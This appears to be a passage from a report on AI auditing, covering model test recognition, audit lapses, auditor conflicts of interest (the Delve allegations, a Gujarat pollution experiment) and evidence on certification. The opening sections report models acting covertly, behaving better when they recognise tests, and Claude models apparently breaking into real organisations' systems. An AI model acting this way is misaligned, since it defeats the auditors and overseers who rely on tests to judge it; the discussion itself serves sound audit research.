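Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which a model acted covertly more often when researchers removed remarks about being tested from its written reasoning, and less often when they inserted them. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which such remarks had little effect on models' behaviour. Another study it cites found that recognising a test and acting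 on that recognition are separate abilities. Neither result is safe to generalise, so auditors should measure the effect for each model they assess.

If a model can recognise tests, the upper bound from the 3/*n* rule could be much too low. Suppose a model recognises 80% of 3,000 tests and behaves especially well in those. Only the other 600 provide evidence about its normal behaviour, so the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. Even the 0.5% figure assumes that the 600 resemble the rest and that the auditor can identify them, which is difficult if the model recognises tests without mentioning it.

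Auditors can make their tests harder for models to recognise. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures how well a model can tell that it is being tested and how easily models recognise a particular test. An auditor could use it to discard the most obvious tests before an audit and publish the recognition rate alongside the results.

White-box access offers a more direct remedy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work from 2025 in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This is a strong argument for giving auditors more than black-box access, although the researchers had created the difference themselves and knew what to look for. An auditor of a commercial model would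 not know in advance how it normally behaved.

Models can also mistake real use for a test, as some of the Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems apparently did. A model that acts recklessly when it thinks nothing is real could look more dangerous in a test than it would be in real use, or could cause real damage if it mistakes real use for a test.

### How long an audit stays valid

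After an audit, companies often replace a model, change its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and any of these could change its failure rate. A customer can also change the failure rate by training a certified model on its own data, even if the data look harmless. Since a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety measures, a certificate for the original model should not automatically cover the customer's version.

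A system can also become less safe even if the company doesn't change it. If users discover a new way around its safeguards and share it online, the prompts it receives next month will be more dangerous than those the auditor used. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that data from a trial release can make tests more realistic but can't account for changes over time.

Repeating the whole audit after each update would be expensive. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has halved the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Rarer failures would require many more. A certifier could instead specify which changes end the certificate, such as further training or access to the internet, and which need only a short retest. This would build on Brundage and colleagues' idea that findings lapse when conditions change. Kim and colleagues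 recommend assessing a system at several stages of its life, partly because faults found early are usually cheaper to fix.

Auditors could also repeat a fixed set of tests at intervals to see whether a model's behaviour has drifted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* proposes such a tool, but calls test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". If a model recognises the tests each time, its scores could stay the same while its behaviour towards real users changes.

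Checking a random sample of real conversations avoids several of these problems. The conversations come from the current system, and the model has no test to recognise. If an auditor read 3,000 of them each month and found no failures, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound on that month's failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. The auditor would need users' consent or strong protection for their privacy, and could still overlook subtle failures. The check would also come too late for anyone the system had already harmed, so it could supplement pre-release tests but not replace them.

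## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Delve case and an experiment in Gujarat

Better access and more test prompts help only an auditor who wants to find failures. In most markets the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year, so an auditor who finds too many failures may lose the client.

### Why a lenient auditor can win

Suppose a software company needs a certificate because its customers ask for one. A strict auditor charges $20,000, works for three weeks and fails 40% of applicants on their first attempt. A lenient auditor charges $6,000, works for two days and passes everyone. The two certificates look the same, and customers never see the auditors' notes. Even a company with excellent security has a reason to pick the lenient auditor, because its customers won't give it credit for passing a harder audit. The strict auditor then has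 to do less work for less money or leave the market.

An auditor paid by the firm it audits may still report honestly because it is honest by temperament, fears a lawsuit or wants to keep its accreditation. Reputation also helps when customers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, as observant Jews can with kosher symbols. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, think recent American history shows that even a few large firms with reputations to protect will not report reliably without a regulator watching them. In every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

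One study compared two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake, a pattern that can arise without anyone offering a bribe.

Most AI audits work the same way. Employers or software vendors pay for New York's bias audits, and companies pay the bodies that certify them under ISO/IEC 42001. With accreditation, another body oversees the certifier, but the client still pays the certifier. METR takes no fee for its work at the leading AI companies, but it still needs them to give it access.

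### What a security audit is supposed to involve

In 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a San Francisco company, of selling security audits that involved little actual auditing. Delve makes software that helps other companies obtain security certificates. These certificates don't cover fairness or other ethical questions, but many of Delve's reported customers were AI companies, and they bought their audits much as companies buy AI audits.

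American business customers usually ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls for protecting data, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The other common document is a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security counterpart to ISO/IEC 42001 for AI. Neither document guarantees that a company is secure. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, stresses that a Type II report covers only specified controls during a limited period.

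In a SOC 2 audit, the supplier describes its systems and signs a statement that the description is accurate. Compliance software can provide draft policies, remind staff about training and collect evidence, such as login records. The auditor has to design the tests, examine the evidence and write the conclusions. If a control requires the board to discuss security every quarter, the software may provide a blank form for the minutes, but the board has to meet and the auditor has to check that it did.

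### The accusations against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. Insight Partners, one of its investors, wrote in *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* that Delve had more than 500 client companies.

In late December 2025, several hundred clients received an email claiming that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports had been open to the public, and that Delve had written the reports itself. Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, replied that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. He called the other claims false and assured clients that their audit reports were still valid.

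The longer accusation came in March 2026, in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026). DeepDelver claims to work for a former client and to have compared notes with others. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among the leaked files and found the same sentence about security software on staff devices in 493 of them. People often repeat that these 493 reports were nearly identical, but the count doesn't show that, because customers who start from the same template will naturally share some sentences.

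The test results are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports gave the same conclusions in the same words, including one sentence with a word missing. Every report also stated that the client had made no significant changes to key staff or their roles, so nobody could test the control for announcing such changes. If each client independently had a 95% chance of getting through the period without a change, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 600,000. DeepDelver also found files that contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its company.

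Still, Delve called these files drafts, and a draft can contain default answers that an auditor is supposed to replace. The table lists the main points in dispute, with Delve's answers as IANS reports them.

| What DeepDelver alleges | What Delve answers | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance | Independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions | The signed reports and the auditors' working papers |
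| Delve gave clients invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place | It supplied standard templates | Asking the board members whether they met |
| Nearly all clients went through two audit firms that approved whatever they received | Customers can choose their auditor, and the firms in its network are widely used | The firms' client lists and records of failed audits |

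If most clients did go to two firms, the payment problem would be worse than usual. An auditor with 200 independent clients loses half a per cent of them by failing one. An auditor that gets all 200 from a single software company could lose them all by annoying that company, even if no client has ever asked for a favour.

DeepDelver is not a neutral witness, and admits that the client it worked for benefited from the arrangement. According to DeepDelver, Delve first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 audit, then dropped the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 after the client mentioned a competitor. The client adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. Some of its customers never opened the finished report, but others asked for the evidence behind it, and the client lost several sales because it had none to show.

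If that is accurate, the client, the software company and the auditor all gained from a quick pass, and the people whose data the client held were worse off. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accounting commentator Oliver, who had not verified the allegations, blames a market that had turned SOC 2 into a "checkbox exercise". Customers who treat the audit as a formality give auditors little reason to be strict.

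### What has happened since

Three AI companies, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced that they were moving from Delve to rival software, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. But Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it was not a Delve customer. Both reports could be right if Lovable had already left.

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, and Kocalar confirmed that the two companies had parted ways, as Infinity Compliance also reports. On 4 April Delve said that "ongoing cybersecurity and forensics investigations" had kept it from commenting earlier. Companies often commission such investigations themselves, so Delve's statement isn't evidence of an official one.

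Delve has also become a defendant in a lawsuit over a data breach. Hackers attacked LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models, and through it reached Mercor, which supplies training data and works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported the breach in April in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. People who had worked for Mercor sued it. According to a Business Insider story carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, one suit also names LiteLLM's maker and Delve, which had helped certify that maker. At least one other suit names only Mercor, according to Compliance Hub.

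A complaint is only an accusation. A company can also pass an honest audit and still be breached. To connect Delve with the breach, the plaintiffs would probably have to show that a proper audit would have found the weakness and that LiteLLM's maker would then have fixed it.

Professional bodies have taken up the wider problem. In June, Kelly (2026) warned company boards about "audit mills" that sell cheap SOC reports, writing in *Boardroom*, a column in the Institute of Internal Auditors' magazine. In August, the AICPA was considering how technology and private-equity ownership affect its rules on auditors' independence (Cohn, 2026, *AICPA weighs PE and tech impact on audit independence*). By early December 2026, no court, regulator or professional body appeared to have published a finding on whether the allegations about Delve were true.

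### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Delve case can't show how much payment by the auditee distorts audits, because the facts are in dispute and there is no comparison group. Duflo and her colleagues had a comparison group and independent measurements of pollution in their two-year experiment on firms that audit factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. They ran the experiment with the state's environmental regulator.

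Gujarat's High Court had required high-polluting plants to submit a yearly audit since 1996. Each plant chose and paid a private firm to do the audit. The firm visited in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent the results to the plant and the regulator.

The old system already had many of the safeguards that people propose for AI auditors. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, and plants that reported a price paid only about $480 on average. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

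The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
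- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to a random 20% of the places where auditors had taken readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants again. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Back-checks can deter cheating even though they miss most plants. If each plant has a one-in-five chance of a back-check, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them will be checked.

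Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to some plants under the old system. The auditors didn't know these visits were possible, so the results show how they audited when they expected nobody to check.

### Fewer false reports and less pollution

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for dust from their boilers, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' figures were also suspiciously close to the limit, as the table shows.

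| Dust readings just under the limit (75% to 100% of it) | Reported by auditors | Measured by engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Many auditors probably made up a number that would pass without attracting attention. If plants had instead been aiming to stay just within the law, the engineers would have found the same cluster.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported violations more often at plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

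The researchers also checked whether the plants had become cleaner, which few studies of auditing do. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the reformed audit system. For one common measure of waste water pollution, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30.

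The average effect came mostly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of it also came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11, though it remained statistically significant. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

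The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, probably because of how the regulator used its powers. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's electricity in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. An honest report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for a slightly dirty one.

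### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the back-checks, because every reformed plant got all four. Testing each part alone would have needed many more plants.

Bonuses for accuracy are a partial exception because they began only in the second year. Reported pollution had been falling at plants under the reformed system, then jumped when the bonuses started, while it stayed flat at plants under the old system. This suggests that the bonuses made auditors report more honestly, but the evidence is weaker than the rest because something else could have changed at the same time.

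Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If plants still choose their auditors, an audit firm can profit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring still has a reason not to measure. A government that copied only the cheapest part could therefore achieve much less than the experiment did.

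The experiment lasted two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors. The central fund used money raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept a compulsory charge. A tentative estimate puts the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but Duflo and colleagues warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

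### Would the same reform work for AI?

Back-checks work best when two honest people measuring the same thing get about the same result. New York's impact ratios come close to this, because a second auditor with the same applicant records should get the same answer. Many controls in a security audit do too. For example, a checker could expose invented board minutes in an afternoon by asking three directors about the meeting.

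Two careful auditors, however, may disagree about whether an impact assessment is thorough enough, and a bonus for matching a second auditor would reward guessing what that person will say. A better check might be to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could give auditors a chatbot trained to manipulate users in a known way, and count how many notice. This would show whether auditors look hard enough, but only for faults the regulator knows how to plant.

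Random assignment also needs enough auditors. In the first year of the Gujarat study, 42 firms audited plants, and more firms wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 organisations doing New York's bias audits, and only a handful of groups have worked inside the leading AI companies. These groups have different specialities, so a lottery could send experts on deception to investigate stolen data. With so few auditors, a regulator would also hesitate to ban one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. These would suit audits of AI companies, but would also give the auditor more time to become friendly with the client.

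Back-checking is harder for an AI audit than it was in Gujarat, where an engineer only had to reach the right pipe or chimney. The second auditor needs the same version of the model, the same records and at least as much access as the first auditor had. The company may have replaced the model by then, so it would have to keep a copy of each audited version and its test data for some months. It would also have to let a second group of outsiders see material that many companies are reluctant to show to the first.

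Finally, the plants in Gujarat were required to submit audits, although about 30% in both groups failed to do so each year. By contrast, a company that dislikes its assigned auditor can give up a voluntary ethics certificate or buy one from a more lenient scheme. Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat where the regulator was likely to punish it. New York sets no minimum impact ratio, so more accurate audits there might only improve the public record of unfair hiring.

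### Other ways to pay and supervise auditors

A compulsory pool would keep industry paying for audits but stop companies from rewarding leniency. Suppose 200 vendors of hiring software each pay $10,000 a year into a fund. The $2 million could pay for 100 audits at $16,000 each, leaving $400,000 to repeat 25 of them. A vendor would pay the same whatever the auditor found, and would not know in advance whether its product would be audited that year. Vendors would still have a reason to lobby for a low charge, which could leave auditors with too little money to do the work.

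A regulator is the obvious choice to assign auditors. An official who picks them personally could be open to favouritism or pressure. A lottery among qualified firms avoids that, as long as the regulator knows enough about AI to decide who is qualified. The EU's AI Act generally lets a company that needs a notified body choose which one to use, so it leaves much of the conflict of interest in place.

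Insurers might make better clients than the companies being audited, because an insurer that relies on a false audit may have to pay for the damage. In October 2026 the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company announced a certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The two organizations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from such systems.

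Business risk overlaps only partly with harm to people. If an AI agent deletes a customer's records, the customer will claim compensation, so the insurer will want to know beforehand how likely that is. If hiring software unfairly rejects a thousand people who never find out, nobody makes a claim. An insurer would therefore be a good client for audits of security and reliability, but a less dependable one for audits of fairness. Insurance also changes the auditor's incentives only if the insurer chooses the auditor. If the AI company picks and pays the auditor to get a cheaper policy, the auditor has the same conflict of interest as before.

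An oversight body supervises auditors without changing who pays them. After a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to register, investigate and fine the auditors of listed companies. Three former heads of America's financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. In November 2026 the board moved to strip 97 firms of their registration, the largest such group in its history (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). That number doesn't show how many audits were bad, because a firm can also lose its registration over missing reports and unpaid fees.

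Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for the auditors of leading AI companies. Gujarat's experience suggests that the power to strike off auditors is not enough, since the regulator there already had that power but little evidence to justify using it. An AI oversight body would need the staff and access to repeat parts of real audits without warning.

New York City would be a sensible place to try all of these measures together. The city could pick half of the hiring programs that need an audit, assign their auditors at random, pay those auditors from a common fund and have someone else recalculate a fifth of the results. It would also have to recalculate some results in the other half, without warning those auditors, to check whether auditors chosen by their clients had reported higher ratios than the records supported.

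## Whether audited and certified organisations do less harm: the measured evidence

Recalculating an auditor's figures shows whether the audit was accurate, but finding out whether audits and certificates protect people requires data on harm, which are scarce for AI. Economists have studied other kinds of checks for much longer, especially in workplace safety, where insurers pay for injuries and keep records of them.

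### Who gets certified and what changes afterwards

Suppose 50 lenders obtain a certificate for their AI software and 50 others don't. The table shows how many creditworthy applicants in every 1,000 their software wrongly refuses.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified lenders | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Other lenders | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The certified lenders could truthfully advertise that they make fewer than half as many mistakes as the others. But four points of the five-point gap were there before anyone had a certificate, because the more careful lenders were the ones that applied. This is a selection effect. The treatment effect is the change that certification itself caused. The other lenders improved by 1 without a certificate, so the best estimate of the treatment effect is the rest of the certified lenders' improvement:

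(4 − 6) − (9 − 10) = −1

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without certification, which nobody can check directly.

Selection can also work the other way. If lenders with bad reputations wanted the certificate most, their figure might fall from 14 to 11. They would still look worse than the other lenders, whose figure was 9, even though certification had spared two applicants in every 1,000.

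Even a comparison of trends can mislead if a scheme admits only companies with good results. America's Voluntary Protection Programs recognise safe workplaces, and members must have injury rates below their industry's average. The economist David Levine explained the problem to a congressional committee (Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*). In his example, 100 firms with average injury rates all adopt a safety method that does nothing. By luck, injuries fall by a third at 30 firms, rise by a third at another 30 and stay the same at the rest. Only the 30 firms where injuries fell can join, so members would appear to have gone from average to much safer after adopting the method. An AI certificate that required a year without serious incidents would create the same illusion.

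### Inspections chosen by lot

A study of random inspections by Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, avoided these problems. From 1996 to 2006, the agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. After inspection, the inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year and 26% lower injury costs than the comparison firms. The improvement seemed to last for at least five years, the longest period they studied.

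The inspectors, whom the employer neither chose nor paid, checked the workplace itself against safety law. They normally came without warning and could order repairs or impose fines.

Levine and the other economists measured injuries using injured workers' insurance claims rather than employers' own logs. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and demand better records, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection while real injuries fall. In the late 1980s the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, and the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled. AI companies' incident counts have the same weakness as employers' logs.

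The inspections had no detectable effect on jobs or on firms' survival. The estimate for sales was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable loss, since it was compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%. The economists also couldn't measure whether the threat of an inspection made other firms safer. If it did, the uninspected firms benefited too, and the comparison understates the effect of inspections.

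Other research mostly points the same way. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of government inspections in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* and found that the risk of injury was about 25% lower at inspected workplaces (margin of error 3% to 43%). Many of those studies did not assign inspections at random, so part of the difference may come from which workplaces were inspected. Schubert and colleagues had also hoped to study inspections by accident insurers, but the insurers withheld their reports for data protection reasons.

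### A certificate for managing safety

OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced, was a standard for managing health and safety at work. As with ISO/IEC 42001, certifiers checked a company's procedures, in this case those for finding and controlling hazards. They did not require any particular injury rate.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official US injury data and found both a selection effect and a treatment effect. Safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. Each additional case of injury or illness was associated with a 21% lower probability of adopting a safety management standard in the next two years, according to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems* (2022). After certification, the number of cases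 fell by 20% compared with similar uncertified workplaces.

This is probably the most encouraging result for supporters of ISO/IEC 42001, because it suggests that checking how a company manages a risk can reduce the harm. But it is weaker evidence than California's, because companies chose whether to seek the certificate. A company that hires a determined new safety manager may cut injuries and apply for a certificate in the same year, and the researchers could not easily have separated the manager's effect from the certificate's. The study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation*. BSI and Bureau Veritas, which both sell these certificates, overstate the result. BSI says the research managed to "conclusively prove" the benefits, and Bureau Veritas claims that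 it "eliminates all doubt".

Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), however, found only a loose link between certification and fewer accidents when they analysed a survey of 5,147 Spanish companies in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*. Certification was more common in accident-prone sectors such as building and metalwork. This is compatible with the American finding, because Viswanathan and colleagues compared similar workplaces, while the Spanish result compares whole sectors. Building firms have more reason than schools to want a safety certificate, but among building firms, the safer ones may still be more likely to get it.

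In the Spanish building sector, certified companies had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, compared with 186 at uncertified ones. But the certified companies were also bigger, and bigger companies in the survey tended to have fewer minor accidents, so we can't attribute the whole gap to certification.

Joo and Baek (2023), in *The consequences of ISO 45001*, compared 652 pairs of similar Korean factories, one certified and one not. Certified factories did better on managers' commitment to safety and on workers' participation. They also averaged 27% fewer injuries (0.24 against 0.33), but the figures varied so much from factory to factory that the difference was not statistically significant. Nor was there a significant difference in deaths. Joo and Baek conclude that certified workplaces do not achieve better safety, but this goes further than their data allow, because a study like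 this could easily miss a real reduction of 20%.

Results may also depend on the industry. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) compared 1,680 firms that joined a scheme in Ontario, Canada, with similar firms that never did. Excluding COVID-19 cases, injuries that kept people off work fell by about 10% relative to the other firms. The figure was 19% for manufacturers, but there was no clear benefit in construction or healthcare. One possible reason is that hazards change less from week to week in a factory than on a building site. If so, companies that keep changing their AI products may benefit less from a similar scheme than manufacturers did.

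### A privacy seal that attracted bad websites

TRUSTe sold websites a seal to reassure visitors about their privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked about half a million popular websites and found that those with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without.

| | Number of sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
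| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the stricter BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is good news about a website only if good sites are more likely than bad ones to have it:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less. The difference shows that operators of untrustworthy sites were keener to get the seal or found it easy to get, not that the seal made any site worse.

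The result depends on what "untrustworthy" means. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, used that company's ratings. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a separate email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed any programs the site offered to check them for spyware. TRUSTe's rules restricted neither junk mail nor spyware. They required a site to disclose how it collected and used personal information, certify its own practices and accept complaints. The privacy policy of Maxmoolah, a site with TRUSTe's seal, allowed it to share users' addresses. Giving the site an email address led to 485 messages a week.

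TRUSTe could fairly object that Edelman tested websites on things TRUSTe had never promised to check. But many visitors seem to have taken the seal as a sign of generally decent behaviour, even though TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications. Websites paid for the seal because it reassured those visitors.

In response to an early version of Edelman's research, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. This is compatible with Edelman's findings, because a site can change its privacy policy to admit that it shares addresses and still share them.

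TRUSTe was also lenient after it issued a seal. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none required a member to change anything. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it publicly claimed to carry out. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case.

The rival seal, BBBOnLine, required websites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the better result could be luck. Its organisers closed the scheme to new applicants, apparently because so few websites had joined. They had issued 631 certificates by then.

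### The certified factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 people. It trapped hundreds of workers in a building with barred windows and one open exit. Three weeks earlier, the Italian certifier RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for working conditions. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*, two inspectors had visited, and the certificate meant that the factory met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety.

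Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, describes an SA8000 audit as an audit of policies, procedures and documentation. RINA maintained that the factory complied with the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since. A man who had worked there for five years told the Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, that fire extinguishers appeared only on the days when auditors came. If that is true, the inspectors could have recorded the extinguishers accurately without learning that they were missing on ordinary working days, though barred windows are harder to explain this way.

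Earlier audits did not prevent the factory fire in Karachi. KiK, a clothing chain that bought from the factory, said an independent firm had audited the site four times "until no fire safety findings were left" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Factory Fire in Karachi*). Repeated audits give little extra protection if managers can prepare for each one.

In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. The verdict does not clear the auditors, because workers need a way out of a burning building whatever caused the fire. But we can't tell from one disaster how often safety certificates are wrong. Certified workplaces could be safer on average, as Viswanathan and colleagues found, even if some are extremely dangerous.

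### Naming companies in public

The best-known before-and-after figures for an AI audit come from one that publicly named the companies, not from certification. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three face-analysis products named in *Gender Shades* and added one each from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not named. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

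| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Error rate in Gender Shades | Error rate in the second audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies ended up with lower error rates than both unnamed ones, which suggests that the publicity helped. But the first audit didn't test Amazon and Kairos, so their improvement can't be compared with that of the named companies. They might have improved just as much from a worse start. IBM's new error rate was also closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's, so publicity alone doesn't explain how much a company improved. These results are now too old to show how well current products work.

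Stronger evidence on the effect of publicity comes from workplace safety. OSHA issues a press release when a fine exceeds a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff are probably much alike, so Johnson's *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) compared what happened near each. It found that after a press release, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. The paper estimates that OSHA would need 210 inspections to prevent as many violations as one press release.

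However, the neighbours improved only where trade unions were strong, probably because bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions but they need a union to press the demand. Applicants rejected by hiring software have no such union, so publishing a bad impact ratio may do less for them than a press release does for factory workers. Microsoft and IBM, by contrast, were selling to businesses that could switch to a competitor.

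### What researchers have measured for AI

Most of the available figures on AI audits measure compliance with audit rules, errors on test data, or incidents that companies chose to disclose, not the number of people harmed. New York's law might have provided evidence on whether audits reduce discrimination, but Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell. Evidence on ISO/IEC 42001 is also limited because the standard is new, whereas Viswanathan and colleagues had two decades of certification records.

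For now, any guess about how AI audits affect harm must rely partly on evidence from other fields, and it depends on why checking worked there. Inspectors in California and auditors in the Gujarat pollution experiment examined the hazard itself, and companies could not choose who came. A bad result could also lead to a fine or, in Gujarat, closure. The three face-analysis companies risked only bad publicity. TRUSTe relied mainly on websites' own statements about themselves, charged them fees, and reportedly withdrew only two seals in its first ten years.

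OHSAS 18001 doesn't fit this pattern. Companies chose and paid their certifiers, usually knew when the auditors were coming, and could pass with any number of injuries. If the 20% reduction is real, certification can work without these safeguards. American employers may have had other reasons to make their safety systems work, since they face government inspections and often pay more for insurance after a year with many injuries. Injuries are also hard to overlook, so managers can usually tell whether a new procedure is helping.

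A lender has less reason to fix software that wrongly refuses applicants, because it may never learn which refusals were mistakes. A certificate for managing AI would therefore probably do more to prevent failures that a company notices and pays for, such as data leaks, than to prevent unfair decisions.

Regulators could test this by choosing whom to audit at random, as Cal/OSHA did with its inspections. An agency with enough staff to audit 50 of 500 lenders could draw lots, then compare the two groups' mistakes a year later. Someone other than the lenders would have to judge a sample of decisions from both groups, because audited lenders might record more of their mistakes without making more. If lenders wrongly refuse 6 in every 1,000 applicants, researchers would need about 86,000 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5 in 1,000, and more if the mistakes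 were concentrated at a few lenders.

There are too few leading AI companies for a trial of this kind, but a large company could randomly choose which of its own AI systems to audit. For example, an insurer with 60 AI programs could send outside auditors to 30 of them, then count how many of each program's decisions an independent reviewer later overturned. A trial this small would probably detect only a large effect.
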